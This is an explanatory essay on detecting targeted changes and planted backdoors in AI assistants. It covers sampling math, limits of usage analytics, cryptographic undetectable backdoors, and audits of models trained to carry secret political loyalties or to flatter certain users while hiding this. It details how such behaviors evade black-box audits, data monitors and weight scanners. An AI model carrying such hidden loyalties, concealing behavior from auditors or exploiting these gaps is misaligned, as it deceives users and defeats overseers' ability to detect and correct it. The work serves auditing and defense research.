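Suppose an automated checker reads all 10,000 answers, flagging 70 percent of the affected ones (its sensitivity) and wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It would raise about 2 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so about 2 percent of its alarms would be right. For half of its alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 4,800.

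Counting the alarms would not help either. The total would rise from about 100 to about 102, but chance typically moves it by about 10 in either direction. To attribute a rise from 1 percent to 1.02 percent to a real change, the tester would have to know the checker's false alarm rate extremely precisely, and measuring it to within 0.02 percentage points would take about 950,000 answers already known to be normal.

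A person could read the 102 flagged answers in a day or two. They would notice a Thai greeting in an English answer, but not a slightly worse legal memo, unless they could compare it with what other customers receive.

Evaluators may also miss a change because it is recorded outside the answer. When Claude Code moved a flagged request from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, it recorded the switch in a separate log event, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had graded.

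All of these difficulties depend heavily on the size of the slice. The table uses the same 50-point effect and the same checker, and varies only that size. The figures are approximate.

| Prevalence among requests | Fall in the average | Requests per arm to detect the fall | Random requests for a 95% chance of including one | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5 points | 11,000 | 100 | 68% |
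| 0.3% | 0.15 points | 1.1 million | 1,000 | 17% |
| 0.03% | 0.015 points | 110 million | 10,000 | 2% |
| 0.003% | 0.0015 points | 11 billion | 100,000 | 0.2% |

### When the slice consists of a few accounts

The rule of three applies only when each request in the sample is a separate chance to encounter the slice. Many targeting rules select accounts, so either all of an account's requests are in the slice or none are. Suppose a reviewer reads 20 requests from each of 500 random accounts, again 10,000 in total. If the targeting rule covers 0.03 percent of accounts, the sample has only a 14 percent chance of including at least one of them.

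If the rule covers one account in a million, a random sample of 10,000 accounts has about a 1 percent chance of including an affected one. For its June report, Anthropic linked about 9,700 survey respondents to their usage data and sampled up to 20 sessions per person to study how people work with Claude, not to find targeted changes. A search for such changes in the same number of random accounts would miss every affected account about 99 times in 100, and reading 200 sessions per person would not improve the odds.

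The choice between sampling accounts and sampling requests matters if the affected account is unusually active. If an assistant has one million accounts and receives ten million requests a day, an account that sends 3,000 automated requests a day makes up 0.0001 percent of accounts but 0.03 percent of requests. A random sample of 10,000 requests would probably include it, while a random sample of 10,000 accounts almost certainly would not. If the account sent only ten requests a day, a tester would need about 3 million random requests for a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

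Clustering also distorts the error bars on an average. *evalci* notes that treating repeated samples as independent observations understates the standard error. If 20 requests always succeed or fail together, they provide no more information than one.

### Zero coverage

A slice's share of a test set can differ from its share of live traffic. If the test set never includes the account, memory or region that activates a change, adding more questions won't reveal the change. For example, a company could run a million benchmark questions through a new account with an empty memory and learn nothing about a rule for people whose saved memories mention a certain employer.

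Tests can also miss a behavior change because of where or when they run. Tests that always run from a server in Virginia cannot trigger a rule that applies only to Canadian users, and tests that run every Monday at noon cannot detect a setting that is active only on weekend nights. Similarly, many Anthropic staff in 2026 used a build of Claude Code that customers did not have, so they could miss problems that customers saw.

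Rules that combine several conditions are even easier to miss. Suppose 5 percent of test requests come from new accounts, 5 percent come from the targeted region and 5 percent concern the targeted topic. If these traits are independent, only 1 request in 8,000 has all three. A benchmark of 2,000 questions could contain about 100 examples of each trait but none with all three.

If a test includes no cases from the affected group, the gap is easy to overlook because the result looks the same as it would if nothing were wrong. Tripling the size of a benchmark makes its average more precise, but the benchmark still won't cover new accounts, regions or hours unless someone adds them.

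### Searching for an unknown slice

If the sample includes the slice, a tester can avoid dilution by dividing the requests into groups and testing each group. But the tester does not know which division would isolate the slice. Suppose the company records ten yes-or-no attributes, such as whether an account is new, paid or European. A targeting rule can require a yes, require a no or ignore each attribute, so there are 3^10, or 59,049, possible combinations. Testing each combination at the 5 percent level would produce about 3,000 false alarms even if nothing had changed.

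The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of tests. A result must then be about 4.9 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of 1.96. In the running example, this raises the sample needed inside the slice only about fourfold, from 12 requests per arm to about 49.

Reaching the slice increases the number of requests needed more than the correction does. At a prevalence of 0.03 percent, about one in 3,300 random requests belongs to the slice, so finding 49 of them takes about 160,000 requests per arm. This is still almost 700 times fewer than the 110 million needed for the overall average. A tester who could create accounts with chosen attributes would avoid most of these extra requests.

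*evalci* offers a less strict correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged results. The library applies its corrections to every comparison, including any a tester might be tempted to leave out of the report.

The search also fails if the recorded attributes do not include the one the rule uses. If a rule lists 300 accounts by name, possibly none of the 59,049 combinations describes them. The tester could instead test each of the million accounts separately. Even after correcting for a million tests, each account would need only about 59 requests per arm, but the tester would have to grade about 118 million requests in total.

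A *scan statistic* looks for a pattern across many results and suits a slice whose members are close together in time or place. The tester moves a window along the data, records the largest excess of failures in any window, and compares it with the largest excess that chance would produce. The tester can estimate the chance figure by shuffling the data many times and repeating the scan each time, which also accounts for overlapping windows.

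Suppose a company grades 1,000 requests an hour for a week and normally finds 200 failures in each hour. The worst of the 168 hours would typically have about 234 failures by chance. An hour with 270 failures would stand out, even though it would raise the week's overall failure rate only from 20 percent to 20.04 percent. A scan is much less useful for 300 unrelated accounts because they have no natural order.

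*Higher criticism* does not require the affected cases to be close together. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) traces the idea to a story in John Tukey's 1976 class notes. A young psychologist ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5 percent level, until a senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

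Tukey proposed testing the number of significant results itself. His score for *n* tests is

√*n* × (share significant at 0.05 − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95)

and he suggested that a value of 2 or more is evidence of a real effect somewhere among the tests. The psychologist's score was about −0.4. With 20 significant results, it would have been about 2.2. Donoho and Jin calculate this score at many significance levels, not just 5 percent, and take the highest value.

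Higher criticism can detect a change too weak to find in any single account by comparing how many accounts exceed each of many thresholds with how many would do so by chance. Suppose a rule affects 300 of one million accounts and worsens each one's test result by 2.5 standard errors. A Bonferroni correction for a million one-sided tests sets the threshold at about 5.3 standard errors, which fewer than one of the 300 accounts would exceed on average. At a threshold of 4, chance would produce about 32 accounts, and the affected ones would add about 20. A total of 52 is unlikely to arise by chance alone. Because higher criticism tries many thresholds, its final score has to be somewhat higher than in a single test to be convincing.

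Donoho and Jin proved that, for very large numbers of tests, higher criticism succeeds wherever the best possible test would, even one designed knowing how many cases were affected and how strongly. It outperforms looking for the single most extreme result when the number of affected cases is roughly between the fourth root and the square root of the number of tests. For one million accounts, that means between about 32 and 1,000 affected accounts. With fewer, looking for the most extreme account works about as well.

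The method shows that some accounts are probably affected, but it does not identify them. The theory assumes independent tests whose results follow a known pattern when nothing is wrong. Real accounts are less orderly. For example, a law firm's work may change from month to month for reasons unrelated to the assistant. A later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), describes variants for other conditions, including tests that assume only that results are symmetric when nothing is wrong.

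### What usage statistics leave out

AI companies can analyze far more conversations than any benchmark contains, but their published statistics mostly describe what people ask for. Anthropic's June report samples conversations every day and tracks usage by the hour. It found that requests for recipes are 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average. The report also classifies the topic, the type of output, how much Claude decides on its own, and the reading level of the text, but none of these measures shows whether the answers were good.

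The data Anthropic released with the report is monthly. If a targeted setting lasted only three days, averaging over a 30-day month would dilute its effect by another factor of ten.

Measures of satisfaction are more relevant but coarse. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives an example that sorts conversations into low, medium and high frustration. Someone who does not know the answer should have been better has little reason to be frustrated. Ratings are also sparse. If users rated one answer in 100 on a service with ten million requests a day, the slice in the running example would produce about 30 of the 100,000 daily ratings.

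Privacy protections make small groups even harder to see. Clio, which Anthropic has renamed Anthropic Insights, discards clusters of conversations that are too small or come from too few accounts. Tamkin and colleagues designed it to hide information that could identify a 15-person business or a village of 100 people. In its public description of the system, Anthropic promises never to analyze the behavior of a specific individual or customer. Privacy is a good reason to withhold this information, but an investigator looking for a change aimed at one small business would need it.

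OpenAI's study of ChatGPT had a similar limit. Researchers ran approved queries in a secure environment that returned results only for groups of 100 or more users, according to a United Nations University article about the study.

Even a group above the minimum may not appear as its own cluster. In a pilot program in 2026, Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organization METR each study about 250,000 conversations through Anthropic Insights. A group that made up 0.03 percent of those conversations would account for about 75 of them. If the group were defined by account rather than topic, its conversations could easily be scattered across dozens of topic clusters, none of which would correspond to the group.

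Outsiders can sometimes recover a suppressed number. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, 70 percent of a cluster of 100 conversations have low frustration and 29 percent have medium, so the one remaining conversation must have high frustration. Outsiders would learn that an unusual conversation exists, but not whose it was or what went wrong. Privacy testers at Imperial College London linked one cluster to a popular open source project, and Anthropic now plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

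Some samples exclude whole groups of customers. The 2026 pilot included no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers, such as a law firm with an Enterprise plan. Its Claude Code data came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. Anthropic's June report does include some API traffic.

According to Tamkin and colleagues, Anthropic's internal safety teams can see more because their runs of Clio do not apply the minimum group sizes, can link results to individual accounts and include some API traffic. These runs still exclude certain accounts, including those of trusted organizations whose data Anthropic has agreed not to retain. The teams mainly use the runs to find users who break the rules, not to detect changes in how Claude treats users.

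Usage analysis has found some narrow problems. Anthropic compared its safety classifiers' decisions with a separate rating by Claude and discovered that the classifiers were wrongly flagging requests for résumé advice and conversations about combat in *Dungeons & Dragons*. Many people had conversations about these topics, so they formed clusters large enough to examine. Conversations from only a few accounts would not form clusters that large.

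Clustering errors can also outnumber the conversations in a small slice. In a manual review, an average of 3 percent of the conversations in each Clio cluster did not clearly belong there, which is 100 times the prevalence in the running example. In its main report on the pilot, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch because researchers see only categories and percentages, not the conversations.

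An investigator who asked Claude directly to look for problems would also get false alarms. Anthropic warns researchers that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. A "nothing notable" option helps, but the remaining false alarms could still outnumber the real cases. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is not useful for identifying rare patterns and cannot prove that a behavior is absent.

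### What cryptography can hide from a tester

More data, better graders and access to every account would ease the problems above, but they might not reveal a change that a skilled developer had deliberately hidden. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some hidden behaviors are practically impossible to find through testing.

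One example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly builds in a backdoor and keeps the key, which lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes to it. The classifier appears to work normally to anyone who doesn't have the key. The bank can confirm the classifier's accuracy on a random set of applications, but that set would almost never include an application that activates the backdoor.

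Goldwasser and colleagues' main theorem covers *black-box audits* of any classifier, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, a standard cryptographic tool that lets the holder of a secret key produce signatures that others can check but cannot forge. If they do, a tester with a realistic amount of computing time has only a negligible chance of finding even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree. Studying examples that activate the backdoor does not enable the tester to create new ones.

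Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a developer can hide a backdoor even from testers who can examine the model's internals and training data. The developer follows the agreed training procedure but tampers with its random choices. The proof covers only some simple models built from random features, and it depends on further assumptions about how hard certain mathematical problems are. They left open whether this can be done with other popular training methods, so the result does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor this thoroughly in a large language model.

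The black-box theorem concerns secret conditions that ordinary inputs almost never meet. A rule that gives worse answers to everyone in one region is much easier to find because every customer there activates it, as would an auditor with an account there. The theorem also does not rule out discovering the change through evidence from outside the model, such as configuration logs, training records or an employee's disclosure.

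Goldwasser and colleagues discuss other defenses. A developer could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed training procedure with honest random choices, but this would take considerably more computation than the training itself and would be much harder to arrange when the client relies on the developer's expertise to design the procedure. Another defense adds random noise to each input, which can disable a backdoor without finding it, but only if the defender knows roughly how far the altered inputs differ from normal ones. They also showed that the signature-based version of their backdoor can survive some further training by the client.

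Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that one common way of installing a backdoor cannot hide it so well. The attacker conveys the activation condition to the model only through the labels on tampered training examples, so training is a procedure for learning the condition from examples. A defender with full access to the model and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to reconstruct the condition. If no practical procedure can learn the condition, the attacker cannot install it this way.

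Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret condition was learnable, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When it was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. This is consistent with the earlier theorems by Goldwasser and colleagues because the developer in those theorems changes the model or the training randomness directly, not just the labels.

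The defender in Kaneko's setup still needs representative examples labeled by whether they activate the behavior, and Kaneko does not claim that these are easy to obtain. If 0.03 percent of ordinary requests activate the behavior, a defender would have to search about 3.3 million requests to collect 1,000 activating examples, and would have to recognize each one.

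## Experiments with planted behaviors and the auditors who searched for them

The proofs about undetectable backdoors describe what an ideal attacker could do. To learn how auditors perform in practice, researchers train a hidden behavior into a model and test whether auditors find it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count misses as well as finds. By contrast, when auditors find nothing in a deployed product, they may have missed something or there may have been nothing to find. Researchers can also control how much the auditors know in advance and whether they can examine the model's weights and training data.

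Much of the recent work concerns *secret loyalties*. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) defines these as cases where someone has intentionally caused a model to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors, users or others affected. The actor, called the *principal*, could be a government, a company or an executive. "Loyalty" here refers to a pattern in the model's outputs and need not involve anything like human allegiance. Grok's searches for Musk's posts had a similar effect, although apparently nobody planted that behavior.

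### A planted loyalty to one politician

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports the most detailed test of a narrow loyalty. Lamerton and Roger trained models from Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to favor one politician, called A in the paper. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would benefit A, the models encouraged the user, even toward violence or sabotage. Otherwise they behaved like standard assistants.

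On 200 new conversations that met the activation condition, each of the three models showed the loyalty about 70 percent of the time. The rate was at most 2.5 percent when the conversation concerned A but the user's intentions were not extreme, and at most 1 percent when an extreme user supported a different politician. An automated judge scored these conversations and agreed with the researchers on 45 of the 50 they checked by hand. All five errors were false positives, so the true rates are probably slightly lower.

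To check that the models behaved normally elsewhere, Lamerton and Roger measured the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between each trained model and its original. At every position in a text, a language model gives each possible next token a probability. If the original model gives a token the probability *P* and the trained model gives it *Q*, the divergence at that position is the sum, over all possible tokens, of

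*P* × ln(*P* / *Q*)

They averaged this divergence over replies in a collection of real chats. Identical models would score zero. If the original model split its probability evenly between two tokens and the trained model split it 55 to 45, the divergence would be about 0.005 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The measured averages were all below 0.006 nats.

Someone who could read both models' probabilities would probably detect a difference of this size within about a thousand tokens. But harmless retraining would also produce a difference, and no one could tell from the figure which topic the training affected. Ordinary chats also rarely include people planning violence for a politician, so the measurement mostly left out the conversations that the training targeted.

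### What the auditors found at each level of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger gave their auditors five levels of knowledge and five ways of questioning the models. The auditors could ask directly about a loyalty, write the beginning of the model's answer, or write the beginning of a supposedly private scratchpad. They could also remove the chat format and let the model continue a text, or let it write both sides of a conversation. Each method used ten prompts, each run three times, for 150 attempts per model at each level of knowledge.

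An answer counted only if the model displayed the behavior itself or revealed the loyalty to A, the extreme views that activated it and the encouragement that followed. Admitting to some hidden purpose was not enough. An automated judge flagged 106 answers, and the researchers read them all and rejected 35, because models often invent hidden objectives when pressed for one.

| What the auditors knew | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
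|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| The activation condition, but not the politician | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| The politician, but not the activation condition | 7 of 150 | 5 of 150 | 9 of 150 |
| Both | 7 of 150 | 20 of 150 | 25 of 150 |

Zero successes in 150 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2 percent. When the auditors knew only the politician, individual methods succeeded in 0 to 17 percent of attempts. The highest rate came from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly, which worked in 5 of 30 attempts.

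Lamerton and Roger do not explain why knowing the name helped auditors more than knowing the condition, but their design suggests it was because the condition depends on the politician. The user must want to take extreme action that benefits A. An auditor who knew only that extreme supporters activated the behavior still had to guess whom they supported, and a wrong guess almost never worked. An auditor who knew the name could talk about A and try different kinds of user.

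The scoring also favored auditors who had the name, because they could put it in the question instead of having to get the model to bring up one particular politician out of thousands. Mentioning A did not by itself create false successes, since the original models scored zero at every level. In one successful attempt on the largest model, the auditor opened by naming A and the model wrote the rest of the conversation. By the third turn, the model was giving practical advice on extreme action.

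A fourth, less selective model also escaped detection at the three lowest levels. It showed the loyalty in 22 percent of near misses and for 19 percent of extreme users who supported other politicians, especially politicians who resembled A. Because of these errors, auditors could have seen the behavior in many more conversations, but general questions about hidden purposes did not lead them to any.

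### Automated audits and their false positives

Petri, an automated tool from Anthropic, conducts longer audits in which an AI model plays the user and adapts to the answers it receives. Automated judges then score the transcript. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri audits of each model at each level of knowledge. Unless Petri was given both the politician and the condition, the two larger models' scores were similar to those of the original models. The smallest model's scores were too noisy to compare.

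With both pieces of information, Petri activated the loyalty in 40 percent of audits of the smallest and largest models and 50 percent of audits of the middle one. However, the 1.5-billion-parameter model without the loyalty training gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of its audits, more often than the trained version. With 20 audits each, the difference could be chance. The planted behavior is largely helping someone with a harmful request, and a weak model that gives in to pressure can do the same without any loyalty.

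Auditors can deal with this problem by changing the politician's name. Lamerton and Roger repeated the audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in A's place, and A stood out on three of Petri's four scores. This paired test of whole conversations distinguished loyalty to A from a general willingness to help extremists, but only because the auditors already knew the condition; when they knew only the name, A no longer stood out.

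### Looking at the training data

The loyalty was much easier to find in the training data than in the model's answers. Lamerton and Roger mixed their planted examples into ordinary chats in three proportions, then asked the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate 100 random conversations from each mixture. It rated how concerning each conversation was as training data, from 1 to 5, and its instructions didn't mention loyalties or politicians.

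When 12.5 percent of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations that received the top rating were planted. At 6.25 percent, three of five were planted, and at 3.125 percent, one of three. Samples of this size would contain about 12, 6 and 3 planted conversations on average, so the monitor probably missed more than half of them. But one example of an assistant encouraging political violence is enough to start an investigation.

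Diluting the training data made the models harder to audit from outside. They still showed the loyalty in 56 to 65 percent of matching conversations, but auditors who knew which politician was involved succeeded only twice in 450 attempts. Petri activated the behavior in 3 of 300 audits across all five levels, each time with full knowledge. But dilution left a larger trace in ordinary chats, where divergence from the original model rose to between 0.020 and 0.024 nats.

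A much smaller share of planted data would also make this kind of monitoring harder. In each sample, the monitor gave its top rating to two innocent conversations, about 2 percent of the innocent ones. Suppose planted examples made up 0.03 percent of a dataset and the monitor still caught 40 percent of them. A reviewer would then have to read about 170 flagged conversations, on average, to find one that was planted, which one person could do in a few days.

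Complicated behaviors also seem to require more training data, which gives a monitor more to find. Under the same training method, a simple backdoor with a fixed phrase and a fixed reply worked perfectly after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty needed a file of about 60,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger caution that other researchers have passed traits to models through data that looks harmless, which such a monitor could miss. The monitor also requires access to the training data, which outside auditors rarely have.

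### Auditors with other tools and more access

In an influential 2025 auditing game, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed. Lamerton and Roger note that directly questioning the model never worked under realistic conditions, but methods for interpreting its internal calculations could recover the hidden objective.

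Human teams are expensive, and they cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them in *AuditBench* with an AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Each had one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, and further training made it less likely to reveal the behavior when asked. The investigator audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per audit, and any correct guess counted as a success.

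With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits. The best tool raised this to 58 percent by having a second AI model write many varied openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text without the chat format. The method did not help when the investigator had to write the openings itself, and the investigator never tried this version in two thirds of the audits where it was available.

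Tools that read or altered the model's internal calculations did worse than the best questioning tools, although they require access to the weights. Some produced useful clues, but the investigator failed to turn them into the right guess. One tool meant to make the models more honest cut the success rate to 22 percent, partly because the models began reporting faults they did not have.

Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51 percent for the easiest type of model and 22 percent for the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

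One behavior in AuditBench closely resembles a change aimed at certain users. The model gave only positive feedback to people who claimed to be Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and none of the tools for reading the model's internals helped. When the investigator had a tool that made the model write the user's messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 audits of another. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator the idea of comparing how the model treated people from different laboratories.

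Lamerton and Roger tried a similar method, in which the model wrote both sides of the conversation, and found nothing at the three lowest levels. Several differences could account for this. The loyalty they planted was much narrower than most AuditBench behaviors, and they required the full description, while AuditBench allowed ten guesses. They also used ten fixed prompts, while the AuditBench tool generated new ones and followed up on the results. Their failure to detect the loyalty at those levels therefore applies to brief audits, and a persistent investigator might have done better.

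### Scanning a model's weights for backdoors

Other researchers look for signs of tampering inside the model. In 2026, Microsoft described a scanner that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behavior it activates. The scanner relies on three patterns that the company found in models with planted backdoors. These models tend to repeat fragments of the data used to plant the behavior. Their attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input affect the next token, processes the trigger phrase almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Incomplete versions of the phrase often activate the behavior too, so the scanner does not have to find the exact wording.

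The scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorized text, then searches that text for suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly they produce these patterns. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reported a low false-positive rate. The scanner needs the model files, so it doesn't work on products that outsiders can reach only through an interface.

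Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes a harder test, in which the planted behavior was writing insecure code. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models. It may also miss triggers that depend on context. The loyalty to A had no fixed phrase or reply, so it would probably be hard for the scanner to detect.

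In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a different approach that also requires the weights. They train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to activate the hidden behavior, so the clean model does not learn it. They then run both models on a broader set of prompts and look for those where the models' internal activity differs most.

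One test model had a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, but not to the topic alone. The method's ranking of prompts scored 0.74, compared with 0.01 for a random order, on a scale where 1 means the most relevant prompts filled the top ten places. Another model favored redistribution only when a prompt both claimed a federal affiliation and asked for a policy position. The method scored 0.32 on this model, compared with 0.02 for a random order, so the combined condition was harder to find, but the method still did better than chance.

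The test prompts deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers, on the assumption that any large collection would contain some. That assumption may not hold for a rule about one small company. Microsoft's scanner also relies on the model having memorized the planted data. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on one of their own backdoors and found only weak evidence of memorization.

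A *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, can instead be used to detect when a hidden behavior begins. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work in which such probes ranked harmful cases above harmless ones more than 99 percent of the time. The probes worked without information about the trigger, but they might fail on another kind of model or if someone trained the backdoor to evade them. An operator could run a probe on live traffic, although false alarms could again outnumber real ones.

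| Method | Access it needs | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions (Lamerton and Roger) | Answers, with control over how they begin | Nothing without the politician's name; up to 17% per method with it |
| Petri audits (Lamerton and Roger) | Conversations, plus an untouched model for comparison | 40–50% with full knowledge, but 70% on one untouched model |
| Training data monitor (Lamerton and Roger) | Training data | 33–71% of top-rated samples were planted |
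| Auditing game (Marks and colleagues) | Weights and training data for three teams, questions only for one | The three teams with more access succeeded |
| AI investigator (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Prompts and answers for the best tool, weights for others | 35.5% with ordinary chat, 58% with the best tool |
| Backdoor scanner (Microsoft) | Weights | Best on fixed replies; weaker on open-ended behavior |
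| Imitation by a clean model (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights and a clean public model | Ranked relevant prompts far above chance |

### The dispute over how easily auditors can find a loyalty

In a 2026 position paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues argue that people can already train open models to have secret loyalties that evade black-box audits. Their research agenda lists gaps in four kinds of defense. Data monitors can miss harmful training examples that look innocent. Behavioral tests have to cover many situations and many people or organizations a model might be loyal to, and the model may act differently when it detects a test. Researchers who examine a model's internals have to distinguish a loyalty from ordinary knowledge about a person. Someone with access to the training process could also tamper with the software that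 monitors the model in use.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) similarly judge that every main defense, from securing developers' infrastructure to monitoring models in use, is significantly underdeveloped. But Banerjee also wrote the best-known case for optimism. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026) counts only about 25 high-priority principals, mostly senior officials and the leaders of AI companies. Including technical insiders at those companies raises the number to between 500 and 2,000. Auditors could test for loyalty to each by name.

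Banerjee also argues that defenders need to catch each principal only once. If they trace a loyalty to the person behind it, the company can fire that person or lock them out, and the authorities can prosecute. By contrast, he says, misalignment (harmful aims that arise by accident in training) offers no list of suspects and can return in the next model. He claims only that loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, and he is not confident that companies have the monitoring and security they would need. Kwon and colleagues agree that having a specific principal to look for helps defenders, so they disagree with him less than it first appears.

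Lamerton and Roger's results partly support the argument for a short list. Once their auditors knew the politician, 150 attempts on each main model produced between five and nine genuine discoveries. Asking the same questions about 25 names would take 3,750 attempts, and 2,000 names would take 300,000. An AI company could easily afford the first search and probably the second. With the diluted models, however, 150 attempts by auditors who knew the politician produced at most one discovery, so an auditor with the right name on the list could still have missed the loyalty.

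Recognizing the right name would be harder than testing it. Lamerton and Roger knew the true loyalty and could reject invented ones, but an auditor with 25 suspects would not know which was right. In one check, with both the name and the condition known, their questions produced nine apparent discoveries in 50 attempts for A and two to four for each of four other politicians. If 24 innocent names each had an 8 percent chance of a false discovery per attempt, the chance that at least one of them reached nine would be about one in three. Further tests of the leading names could identify the right one.

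That check also relied on knowing the activation condition. Lamerton and Roger suggest running about 20 Petri audits for each combination of plausible principal and condition, but they consider a broad search too expensive. Testing 25 principals under 20 conditions would take 10,000 audits, which seems feasible for a large developer, but testing 2,000 principals under the same conditions would take 800,000. Banerjee expects loyalties to involve fairly predictable misbehavior, which would keep the list of conditions short, though nobody has shown that this holds for real attackers.

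None of these experiments tested whether defenders could trace a loyalty to whoever planted it. In Lamerton and Roger's study, the researchers had planted the loyalty to A, so identifying A would have led investigators to the wrong person. An enemy could also plant a loyalty to someone to discredit them. Banerjee's argument depends on reliable tracing, and he concedes that state intelligence services are hard to keep out. Evidence identifying an attacker would have to come mainly from access logs and training records.

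A short list of beneficiaries also does not help if the change is defined by whom it harms. If a company's model gave worse advice to one law firm, an auditor would have to consider every customer a possible target. The AuditBench model that flattered Anthropic researchers posed the same problem. The investigator found the behavior by discovering which users to imitate, which a list of powerful people would not have revealed.

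Banerjee also proposes comparing models from different companies, since one attacker is unlikely to have compromised them all. This could expose a loyalty if the comparison included a conversation that activated it. On ordinary chats, a loyal model may differ from its original version by less than 0.006 nats, while models from different companies differ for many reasons unrelated to loyalty.

The experiments also provide little evidence about how often an audit of a frontier model would succeed. The models tested had at most 70 billion parameters, and researchers had given most of them a single behavior through brief extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such training alters a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, which may make the behavior easier to find than one that developed more diffusely. A frontier model also has many accidental quirks that could mislead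 auditors.

Auditors could do better with more capable investigator models than the small 2025 model used in AuditBench, and such models are now available. Attackers could also improve. The loyalty to A appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the test set, but Lamerton and Roger expect that someone with more resources and better data could make it work in more situations. That would make the loyalty more useful to its principal but also give auditors more conversations in which to notice it.

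## How memory and user details change answers

The loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's models appeared when a user expressed certain views during the conversation. An assistant with memory can also respond to what a user wrote weeks earlier, so two people who type the same question may get different answers even if nobody has planted a hidden behavior in the model.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, explains that the user can ask the assistant to remember something, or the model can pick out and store information that might be useful later without being asked. The second way seems far more common. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) covers 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 users in four countries of the Global South. The system had created over 95 percent of the stored memories without an explicit request, sometimes turning questions about passing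 symptoms into a lasting health profile. Many users therefore have little idea what information their account adds to a question.

### The Princeton audit of ChatGPT

In an audit described in CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) measured how memory affects ChatGPT's answers about an election. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, just before the US midterms, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. The participants reported their party, ideology, feelings toward each party and voting plans. The researchers never gave this information to ChatGPT, although it may have inferred some of it from earlier conversations.

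Each participant installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own account. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice, such as whom to support in Texas if the cost of living matters most to you. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide personal details.

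Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored each answer from −3 (favors the Democratic side) to +3 (favors the Republican side). They had no information about whether memory was on.

Personalized answers differed from unpersonalized ones by about 0.1 points more on the seven-point scale (0.12 standard deviations) than two unpersonalized answers differed from each other. If memory had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in 1,000 audits. With memory on, answers also moved toward the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, a result that chance would produce less than once in 20 audits.

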